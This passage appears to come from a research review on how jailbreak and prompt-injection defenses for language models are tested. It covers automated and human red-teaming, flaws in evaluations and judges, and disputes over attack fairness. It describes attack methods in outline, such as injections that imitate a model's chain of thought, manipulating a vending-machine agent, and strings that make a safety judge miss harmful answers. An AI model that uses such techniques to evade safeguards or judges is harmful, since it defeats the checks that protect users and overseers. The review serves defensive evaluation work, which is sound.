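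Still, the result is strong evidence that a trained agent can beat a typical human attack when somebody else has specified the scenario and the goal. Wallace and colleagues claim no more than that, and they say people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, where Li and colleagues' attackers had done so well.

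An early version of GPT-Red found a new type of prompt injection that imitates the target model's chain of thought, so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research group independently found the same type at about the same time.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

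In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's discoveries reusable. Before writing an attack, their agent had to state why it should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. The system kept an explanation only after several tests had confirmed it. The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each tested with three models.

In the final test, the system had one attempt at each new task and no feedback. Its success rate averaged 47.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 32.8% for the best of five earlier automated methods. But the ready-made attacks published with the benchmarks averaged about 37% on the same tasks, only about 10 percentage points lower than the new system, and did slightly better than it on one benchmark. Mao and colleagues did not compare their system with people.

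One of their experiments shows that results on practice tasks can mislead. When they removed the part of the system that regularly checked the explanations for mistakes and gaps, the success rate on practice tasks fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the success rate on new tasks fell by 17.8 points.

### Cost, repeatability and coverage

Human testing is expensive. In Li and colleagues' study, one full-length attempt at each of the 240 requests would take 120 hours per defense, not counting second attempts or reviews. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. By comparison, the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

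*Claudini* allowed 10¹⁸ operations for attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate the cost of fine-tuning, one graphics processor would perform that many in about 42 minutes, for about $2. This excludes the cost of inventing the algorithm, but an attacker can reuse it on any model whose weights are available. Training GPT-Red took far more computation, about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which few organizations could afford.

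Automated attacks are also easier to repeat than human ones. Anyone can rerun the released code from *Claudini* with the same budget, although the results of a random search will vary. Repeating a human study requires finding people of similar skill, and Li and colleagues' team changed during the work. They published 537 of the successful conversations, but replaying these on a new defense is a static evaluation. Only OpenAI can rerun GPT-Red, which it keeps private so that attackers can't use it.

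The argument for keeping people involved is that they find weaknesses algorithms miss. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the released circuit-breaker model, but people broke it more often (70.4% of the time, against 51.7%). A developer who chose between the two using automated tests would have picked the one weaker against people. Algorithms also had more trouble than people with some subjects, such as harassment and bullying.

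Human attackers also have limits. The attackers without biology training struggled to recover specialist knowledge, and people can't come up with the optimized token strings that *Claudini*'s programs find. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

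## Why did the original tests miss the failures?

Most of these defenses had passed some kind of test before other researchers broke them. The same faults recur in the tests across papers, and many tests had several. Most of these faults make a defense look stronger than it was, but a few make an attack look more successful than it was.

### Old prompts

A test can produce a low attack success rate because its attack prompts are outdated. Nasr and colleagues describe reusing known attack prompts as common practice, and their examples include reports from xAI and Meta's Llama team. Those prompts worked on earlier models when they were published, but later models may well have learned to refuse them.

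*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reported this problem in 2026. The original plan was to test two small models from 2024 on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two popular sets of harmful requests. Even without a defense, the attack success rates were only 0.7% on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench, so a defense that did nothing could have shown a rate below 1% on AdvBench. The study switched to HarmBench, where the undefended models gave harmful answers to 34.0% and 21.7% of requests.

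Meta-SecAlign's 2% on AgentDojo had a similar weakness, since the fixed attack succeeded only 14.7% of the time without the defense.

### Attacks that ran badly

Even a strong attack can miss a defense's weakness if its settings are wrong. A badly chosen learning rate hid the weakness of circuit breakers, and a short warm-up hid TAR's.

Much smaller details can have the same effect. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 2 on 100 HarmBench requests. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token, so GCG's target opening has to begin with it too. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests with the token and 63% without it. Omitting the token causes no error message and is invisible in the finished text, so a researcher could easily overlook it.

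They then ran several versions of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The versions differed in the chat template, the numerical precision of the weights and the rule for excluding unusable tokens. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropping the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%. When a paper compares its own GCG result with one copied from an earlier paper, the difference may therefore come from the code.

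### Attacks that aimed at the wrong thing

GCG and several other attacks are designed to make a model begin its response with a fixed opening supplied by the dataset. A model can produce that opening and then avoid giving a harmful answer, which is why Geisler and colleagues did much better against circuit breakers after they replaced this objective.

Some models are also less likely than others to produce the stock opening. Beyer and colleagues measured its likelihood as a reply to a harmless request about a programming library and found it extremely low for several models with added safety training, including those with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. They suspect that the defenses' training data contained answers with similar openings. Such models may have learned to avoid a phrase, which would make them look robust to any attack that depends on it. R2D2, which was trained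 against GCG, fits this pattern. GCG rarely beat it, while PAIR, which relies much less on the opening, usually did.

### Too few tries

Many tests give the attacker one try per request, but a real attacker can ask again. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that twenty tries all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With 100 tries, it is over 99%. A paper could truthfully report 5%, 64% or 99% for the same defense, so a success rate means little without the number of tries.

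Real attempts are often not independent. Beyer and colleagues note that most academic tests have the model always choose its most probable next token. Repeating a prompt then achieves nothing, because the answer is the same every time. Deployed chatbots usually pick at random among likely tokens, so repetition can work on them. An attacker who learns from each failure should have a better than 64% chance of success, while one whose account the provider suspends after three attempts will have a much lower chance.

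Requests also differ in difficulty, and a reported 5% is only an average over them. Here are four invented cases with the same average:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0 for the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 50% for one request in ten, 0 for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in twenty, 0 for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

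For a given average success rate per try, the success rate after many independent tries is highest when all requests are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the attacker wastes tries on requests where the attack has already worked or never will. So at an average of 5% per try, twenty independent tries can achieve a success rate of at most 64%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict what a patient attacker would achieve. They assume that the chance of success per try varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, this gives:

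ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

ASR@N is the share of requests broken within N tries, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The subtracted term is the share of requests still unbroken. If α is 0.4, for example, doubling the number of tries leaves about 76% of those requests unbroken. A smaller α means slower progress, because more of the requests are nearly impossible to break.

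Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks and two models. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Simply plugging in each request's observed success rate was off by 12.0 points, largely because this predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never have one.

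The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack strings. The random attack was ahead by the fifteenth try, and within 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

In the main test in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a second language model got up to ten tries per request and read the defended model's replies. Against the best defense on Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 48 of 100 sampled requests, while fixed prompts had succeeded on 11. It still succeeded on 41 when the replies were hidden, so most of the gain came from trying again with new wording. However, the attacker was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a more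 capable one might have learned more from the replies.

### A narrow format

Tests with a single prompt missed the longer conversations that people used to get past circuit breakers and similar defenses. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common test sets consist mainly of short, single-turn requests in English, many with nearly the same structure. They think this helps explain why attacks as simple as translating a request have worked. Testing in other languages is hard because the models used to grade responses were also trained mostly on English.

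Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Changing only the question format raised the first TAR model's score on dangerous biology.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A model can score low on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to safety. The model trained with TAR may have scored low on dangerous knowledge partly because TAR damaged its general abilities.

Some requests in the standard sets are also only debatably harmful. AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. A model that answers one may be doing what its developer intended, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack.

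The samples are also often small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Papers have used as few as 40 requests, and many don't explain how they chose them. The interval applies only to requests like those in the sample, so the uncertainty about real use is larger. But Beyer and colleagues accept that a small sample is enough when the effect is large. Meta-SecAlign was tested on only 80 scenarios, but its drop in performance was far too large to be noise.

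### Judges that see harm where there is none

The faults so far mostly cause tests to miss successful attacks, but a bad judge can also count failed attacks as successes. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared HarmBench's judge with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The judge flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful (here 0.835).

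This correction can fail badly for a good defense, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Gao's figures imply that the judge flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it did the same with a model that gives harmful answers only 2% of the time, the measured success rate would be nearly 18%, though only about a ninth of the flagged answers would be harmful. Multiplying by 0.835 would still leave almost 15%. The true error is probably smaller, since most of a well-defended model's answers are plain refusals that are easy to judge, but precision measured on one set of answers can't be assumed to hold for another.

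An automated judge's errors can also favour one model over another. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues read the automated scores off a chart as 87.5% and 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had scored both models too low, but Claude by more. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall findings sound, because they also rest on larger internal tests.

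In a much larger comparison of over 5 million answers, the gap between the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges varied by up to 25 percentage points from one attack to another.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this using human labels. One of the attacks it compared was Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate in that comparison, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. Feng and colleagues' letter-changing attack is a version of Best-of-N, so judging errors may account for some of its rise to 92.6%.

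An attack can also optimize the judge's score directly, as the REINFORCE attack on circuit breakers did. It may then find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The paper's main finding is that judges do little better than a coin flip, but this describes their accuracy only on doubtful answers. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, because it reports 1,437 harmful answers out of 6,642 but gives the share as 78%.

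### Judges that miss harm

Ordinary chat models used as judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Gao tested three small ones, which caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, perhaps partly because Gao did not tune their instructions. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. With a judge like this, a defense could look effective just by teaching the model to say it refuses before it complies.

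This trick almost never worked on HarmBench's judge. But the judge's weights are public, so Gao could use them to search for strings that would make the judge miss harmful answers. With these strings added, the judge failed to flag 21 of 30 harmful answers that it had previously flagged with high confidence.

### Do jailbroken models still give good help?

An answer can be harmful in intent and too poor to be any use. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) proposed a way to measure the loss on tasks with known answers:

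jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

A tax of 0 means the jailbroken model is as capable as before, and a tax of 1 means it gets nothing right. If the tax were always high, reported success rates would greatly overstate the danger.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much accuracy models lost under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Part of the difference arose because many of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which the weaker models could not always decode.

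Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied most on recall. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% on the exam questions under the strongest automated attack on Anthropic's filters. The loss may not be as small on long pieces of work, because a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average in a preliminary test on an agent task.

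Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model much less capable. The evidence supports this for jailbreaks that get around refusals or filters. The evidence is weaker for circuit breakers, which work partly by garbling the answer itself, and Anthropic has not reported that any of the tested models used them.

### What does a low static score support?

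If few fixed prompts break a defense, similar prompts will probably fail too. For example, if none of 300 prompts succeeds, and they are a random sample of the prompts a group of users sends, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of that group's prompts would succeed. This helps estimate the risk from people who paste in old jailbreaks. A high success rate on fixed prompts is more informative, because it shows that the defense fails against even a weak attacker.

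The inference fails when somebody searches for a prompt, because a search can find failures too rare to turn up in a sample. If one in 100,000 possible prompts works, a test of 300 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one that does. An attacker who tries 256,000 random prompts, the number of queries in a standard GCG run, has a 92% chance of finding one, and using gradients or the model's replies can make the search much faster.

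A successful search also produces prompts that fit their target closely. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* replayed attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model, once each, against Llama with the same defense, and only 7% worked. Adding earlier successful attacks to a fixed test set may therefore do little to test a new defense.

### Do static scores at least rank defenses correctly?

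Static scores could be far too low and still be useful if they rank defenses correctly. The best evidence that they do comes from another paper by some of the same researchers, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked 33 open models with six methods, using a total of 727 prompts per request, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. They then compared the results with those from asking each harmful question once.

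The plain questions rarely succeeded, but across model families they ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set of attacks did. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means identical order, and the two tests agreed on which model ranked higher in about nine of every ten pairs. The plain questions took about a second of computing time per request, and the full set took nearly half an hour.

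This is a surprisingly good result for such a small test, but the study only shows that one kind of static test predicts another, because the six attacks used their recommended settings and nobody fitted them to particular defenses. The models also ranged from almost unprotected to heavily defended, which makes them easier to rank than defenses that all score near zero. The method needed at least 50 requests because a smaller sample can easily contain no successes when scores are that low.

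The 2026 study of layered defenses made a closer comparison. It tested two ways of changing the prompt: a self-reminder, which adds a note about safety after the user's message, and Spotlighting, which marks the message as data. The layered defense combines them and has the model review its own answer. The table shows success rates on 300 HarmBench requests, first with fixed prompts and then with the attacker model that gets ten tries:

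| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The order of the defenses on Qwen stayed the same. On Llama, Spotlighting looked slightly better than the self-reminder against fixed prompts, but it was almost twice as easy to beat when the attacker had ten tries. The paper describes this as a wrong ranking, which is a little strong, because the difference with fixed prompts was only three requests out of 300 and could easily have been chance. But the fixed-prompt results would have given a developer choosing between the two no warning of the large difference that appeared later. The attacker was still generic, so an attack fitted to each defense might change the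 order again.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50.0% for attacks that revised their injections, even against the prompt-injection defenses with the lowest attack success rates on static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. The size of the gap between static and adaptive results is uncertain, because the static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues say that a defense that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easier ones to beat with a new attack, though their own results can't be used to rank defenses.

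Static scores can distinguish a very weak model from a fairly strong one. But most new papers need to compare two defenses that both score close to zero, and there is little reason to trust static scores for that comparison.

A single adaptive attack may also rank defenses incorrectly. SecOPD, for example, resisted a trained attacker but not a search attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defense, sometimes reports a lower attack success rate than the static attack it starts from. This happens mostly with weak defenses, which let blunt commands through more often than subtle ones. The benchmark also has to produce a new injection even where the old one worked better. A real attacker could keep the old one, so *AutoDojo* treats the better of the two results for each target as the minimum that an attacker could achieve.

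## When a defense is broken, was the attack fair?

A successful attack doesn't always settle whether a defense works. The defense's developers may object that they never claimed to protect against an attacker with that much access, money or information. These disputes concern access to the model, the compute budget, knowledge of the defense, the number of tries or turns, the kind of tampering, and what counts as success.

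Whether an attack was fair depends partly on whether the developers' published claim covered it and whether anything would stop a real attacker from doing the same. An attack may refute the claim but threaten few users, or it may fall outside the claim and still put users at risk.

### Access to the model

The repaired embedding-space attack on circuit breakers in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) needs access that users of a closed chatbot don't have. But the original circuit breakers paper had already tested the defense against attacks that use this kind of access.

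Schwinn and Geisler doubted the low attack success rates in the circuit-breaker paper because earlier work in other fields found that an attack with no limit on its continuous input should always succeed. Their attack was therefore a fair test of the published figures. They thanked the circuit-breaker team for releasing its code and models and for helping with the evaluation.

The fairness of a prompt-injection attack depends partly on whose copy of the system the attacker can access. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers can plant text in websites, emails or files but cannot see the inputs or outputs of the model inside the victim's agent. This is reasonable for the victim's copy, but an attacker can often buy or install the same product and practise on it.

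Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection contest in which participants could not read the model's responses. The grand prize winner objected that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Microsoft noted that people had built successful attacks without seeing the responses. The restriction is realistic for a company's private agent, but too generous to the defender of a public product.

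In the twelve-defense study, Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack each filter's confidence score. Anyone who downloads an open filter can get this score, but a hosted filter may return only a verdict. Repeating the attack without the score would show how much it helped.

### The compute budget

Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, define a defense's success relative to how much training the attacker can do. Let t(θ) be the smallest number of training steps that makes a model with weights θ exceed a chosen level of harmfulness. They want a defense to make t(θ) as large as possible, and call it viable if t(θ) exceeds the number of steps the attacker can run.

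This leaves open which attacker they mean. In an online discussion of RepNoise, a researcher pointed out that fine-tuning once on 10,000 examples costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model. The researcher suggested assuming an attack budget of at least $1 million if the threat was the open-source community, and 1–10% of the cost of training from scratch if it was a state or a large terrorist group. One of RepNoise's developers agreed that their tests used "baby" sized attacks and that such defenses would not affect groups able to train their own models. The developer still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone with a smaller budget, especially if governments could one day trace large training runs.

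Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, set a similar limit. They assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the original training compute, because that attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. The reasoning is sound, but their tests stopped far below that limit. If each step used 64 examples of 2,000 tokens, 5,000 steps would cover 640 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. In a talk on the work, co-author Mantas Mazeika warned that releasing a model gives it to everyone, "including terrorist groups and death cults". Some of those groups could afford a larger attack than the ones tested.

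The budget did not matter much in TAR's case, because the fine-tuning attacks by Qi and colleagues used 1,000 steps each, a fifth of the number that TAR had reportedly resisted. For other defenses, developers could determine whether the budget matters by plotting harm against compute for the defended and undefended models, up to the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

### Knowledge of the defense

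MELON re-runs an agent with a hidden request in place of the user's and checks whether the agent repeats any actions. Zhu and colleagues tested it against four fixed attacks. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average, compared with 16.06% without MELON.

The search attack did far better even without knowledge of MELON, and full knowledge added only 19 percentage points to its success rate. Nasr and colleagues report that, with full knowledge, the attack quickly found injections that gave the model different instructions for when it was only summarizing. A defender might call that version of the attack unfair because the attacker knew the hidden request.

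The hidden request seems easy to replace, like the small secrets that security researchers accept. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions of it, including a translation task and a grammar check, and the strongest fixed attack's success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. But MELON's developers can't replace the second run, and an injection might exploit it without naming the hidden task.

Defenses are also becoming harder to keep secret. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop abstract, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defense's code, uncover its hidden prompts and write attacks tailored to it. The assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three defenses, including MELON.

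A fair test would give attackers the defense's design and code, then choose a new hidden request before scoring their attacks. Any protection that remained would not depend on keeping the method secret. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend that companies give human testers full details of their defenses.

The MELON paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with n hidden requests. This version averages the similarity between the agent's real action and its actions in the n extra runs, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity during an attack, and μ is greater than θ, then:

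chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.03%. But an attacker can lower μ with an injection that makes the agent behave differently in the extra runs. If μ falls to 0.3, the same kind of inequality limits the chance of catching the attack to about 0.03%. The theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds, and adding more hidden requests makes detection even less likely.

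### One example, many tries

When Confirm Labs broke circuit breakers on one request with GCG, the group called this a moderate vulnerability, and an online argument followed.

One critic objected that Confirm Labs had tuned its attack on a single example and then tested it on the same one. The critic wanted to know "the increase in attacker burden", and said that a defense would be very strong if it made GCG need four times as many runs per success. Another participant replied that a single case can be informative because a security method's worst-case performance matters. Confirm Labs noted that it had needed to try few openings.

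The critic was right about this evidence. The original paper had already reported a few successful GCG attacks on the same model, so one more did not contradict it. Even if the group had picked its request at random, one success in one attempt would be consistent with any success rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. A single success therefore can't show how much harder the defense makes an attack.

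Geisler and colleagues' improved GCG succeeded 73% of the time without circuit breakers and 23% of the time with them. An attacker would therefore need about 4.3 attacks per success instead of 1.4, roughly three times as many. Circuit breakers thus provide a real improvement, but this result applies only to that attack.

Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any of 20 answers was harmful. That choice is open to a similar dispute, which a paper can avoid by also reporting how often a single answer is harmful.

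Developers can also truthfully limit their claims to attacks that use a single prompt, but most chatbots let people continue for many turns. A limit on turns or attempts protects users only if the provider enforces it, for example by ending a conversation after the safeguard triggers.

### The kind of tampering

Researchers define "tampering" differently. Hossain and colleagues include changes to a model's activations. Tamirisa and colleagues originally included any attack that directly modifies the weights, but they tested only fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues read their claim as covering only fine-tuning, and Tamirisa and colleagues' revised paper limits it to supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. Abliteration edits the weights without training, so it fits their original definition but not the revised one.

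It is reasonable to defend against only one kind of attack, such as fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls this an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. People who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or activations with much less effort, so they have no reason to choose the harder method. A defense against fine-tuning alone is more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights private, since its customers can't edit the weights directly.

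Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, also disclosed in advance that higher learning rates or more data could defeat it, and they warned readers not to consider it a comprehensive defense yet. Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the original learning rates, so their result doesn't depend on this known weakness.

A claim that excludes high learning rates still needs a justification, because an attacker can change the rate with no extra effort. Testers could raise the rate until the model is too damaged to be useful, which is the practical limit.

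The TAR dispute was also about which model to test. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) asked people to use the second TAR model for evaluations, in a request posted in *tamper-resistance*, the method's code repository. Qi and colleagues did so for their main fine-tuning tests and also kept their results for the first model. This seems the fairest solution, because testing the first model checks whether the original results were sound, while testing the second gives the method its best chance.

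The TAR team revised its paper to average each attack over three random seeds, which answers one of Qi and colleagues' criticisms. Average accuracy on dangerous biology questions after an attack was 35.2% in the revision, up from 31.3% in the earlier version, although the set of attacks had also changed. Four of the 26 attacks restored accuracy to 60% or more. The team said it had managed to patch particular weaknesses, and argued that future work could therefore easily fix TAR's weakness against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates.

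### What counts as success

The critic of Confirm Labs also warned that an apparent jailbreak may fail on requests that need detailed knowledge. A defender can reasonably ask for evidence that the answers were harmful. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of their apparent successes by hand and found one mistake. They also checked 20 apparent failures and found three harmful answers, so their judge probably had not inflated the success rate. Checking both groups takes little work and guards against errors in either direction.

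People can also dispute whether an attack's goal is fair. MELON compares only the agent's tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded it and found that 48 achieved their goal through the agent's written response, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. They listed these as failures of their own defense, although a stricter reader might consider them outside its purpose.

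Zhu and colleagues were less strict about false alarms. MELON stopped nine of 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. The researchers argue that these requests are real security risks. That may be true, but a user who wanted the list done would still see the task fail.

### Claims like the rating on a safe

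Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrow claims that others can test, and they compare such claims to the rating on a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert who attacks it for 15 minutes with a limited set of common burglary tools. Because the rating specifies the attacker's skill, equipment and time, it doesn't cover an hour-long attack with better tools.

A similar claim for TAR might be that an attacker who fine-tunes the model for up to 1,000 steps, by any common method, cannot raise its biology accuracy above 40% in the best of five runs without ruining its other abilities. Qi and colleagues' results would refute this claim, but there would be much less room to argue about whether the attack was fair.

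The comparison works better for hosted models than for open ones. A 15-minute delay is useful if an alarm brings a guard in ten. A provider can similarly notice repeated attacks and suspend the account, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. A rating for a language model would also need a date, because new attack programs could make it obsolete.

Developers could also abuse narrow claims. A promise to resist 28 listed fine-tuning settings is easy to test, but it offers little protection if the attacker can use a setting that isn't on the list.

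### Does raising the cost help?

The best argument for imperfect defenses is that they can be useful without stopping everyone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a defense that cuts p from 50% to 5% raises the average from 2 attempts to 20. The attack is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than the money and effort those attempts take. Many attackers have little money, skill or patience, so this could prevent a lot of harm even if a determined expert still got through. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they still think filters are useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

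This argument needs evidence about the easiest attack that works, rather than an average over many attacks. The increase in effort also has to be large enough to matter. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries before a successful attack by only 23, which would deter few attackers.

It also matters whether each attacker has to pay. If a defense raises the cost of finding a jailbreak from $10 to $1,000 but 500 people share the result, the cost per person is only $2. Altered copies of open-weight models can be shared in the same way. Cost is a better deterrent against prompt injections that an attacker must fit to each victim's task, because the attacker has to pay again every time.

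Attackers also have alternatives. Tamirisa and colleagues reason that someone with enough compute would train a new model instead of attacking theirs. By the same reasoning, someone who can download an equally capable undefended model has no need to attack the defended one. A defense can therefore add no more work or expense for an attacker than switching to the best alternative would.

Finally, even if researchers know what resources an attack requires, they can't tell who will be deterred without evidence about real attackers, such as how many attempts people make before they give up, or whether abuse falls after a provider adds a defense. Developers would also need to repeat the measurements, because coding assistants can now do some of the work that used to require an expert.

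### A broken claim and a useless method

An attack's effect on a published claim can be quite different from its importance to users:

| Attack | Does it contradict the claim? | Who has most reason to care? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space attack on circuit breakers | Yes. The original paper reported low success rates for this kind of attack. | People who rely on the defense in open models |
| Fine-tuning TAR for 1,000 steps | Yes. The claim covered up to 5,000 steps. | Anyone who releases a model and relies on TAR to hide dangerous knowledge |
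| Abliteration of SEAM, the self-destructing safeguard | No. SEAM is designed to stop harmful fine-tuning. | Anyone who releases a model's weights |
| Persuasion through the agent's written response under MELON | No. The developers disclosed this weakness. | Users who act on an agent's advice |

A defense can also remain useful after its main claim fails. Qi and colleagues distinguish between preventing deliberate attacks and preventing ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident. A defense that fails against deliberate attacks might still prevent accidents, but showing this requires separate evidence.

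That evidence is mixed for RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues found that fine-tuning the defended model on several harmless writing tasks did not make it more harmful. They also reported that RepNoise could mitigate two earlier attacks that use only harmless examples. But Qi and colleagues largely undid the defense with two sets of atypical harmless examples. One set trained the model to adopt a different persona, and the other came from earlier research on which harmless examples most damage safety training. An ordinary user would be less likely to choose such data by chance, so RepNoise may still prevent some accidents.

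## What should a defense paper have to show before publication?

Many of these disputes arose because a defense's developers had tested it less thoroughly than later attackers did. Researchers have proposed standards for such tests since 2019, first for image classifiers and then for language models.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist of common faults in their 2019 guidance. They knew of several broken evaluations for every item, in which following that piece of advice would have exposed the problem. They considered these omissions serious enough to invalidate a paper's claims:

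- a precise threat model
- an adaptive attack on the complete defense
- the code and the trained model
- accuracy on pictures that nobody has attacked
- basic checks that the attack works, such as whether more steps do better than one
- a curve of attack success against the size of the perturbation, continued until the attack always succeeds
- all the settings of the attacks

Developers can also test the attack itself by running it on an undefended model, on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model they have deliberately weakened. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defense is not evidence of robustness.

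The checklist includes releasing code because outsiders otherwise have to rebuild the defense. The researchers who re-attacked the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues want developers to release the same model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the whole defense on an input.

They also warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could meet all of them, and one of the strongest defenses of the time, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not meet every item. They therefore begin the list by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly.

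Most of the checks have a counterpart for language models:

| Check for an image classifier | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Report accuracy on unaltered pictures | Report over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks |
| Change the attack's loss to suit the defense | Score the whole answer, and penalize detection if there is a detector |
| Double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed | Increase the number of tries until the success rate levels off |
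| Remove the limit on the perturbation and confirm that the attack always succeeds | No exact counterpart |

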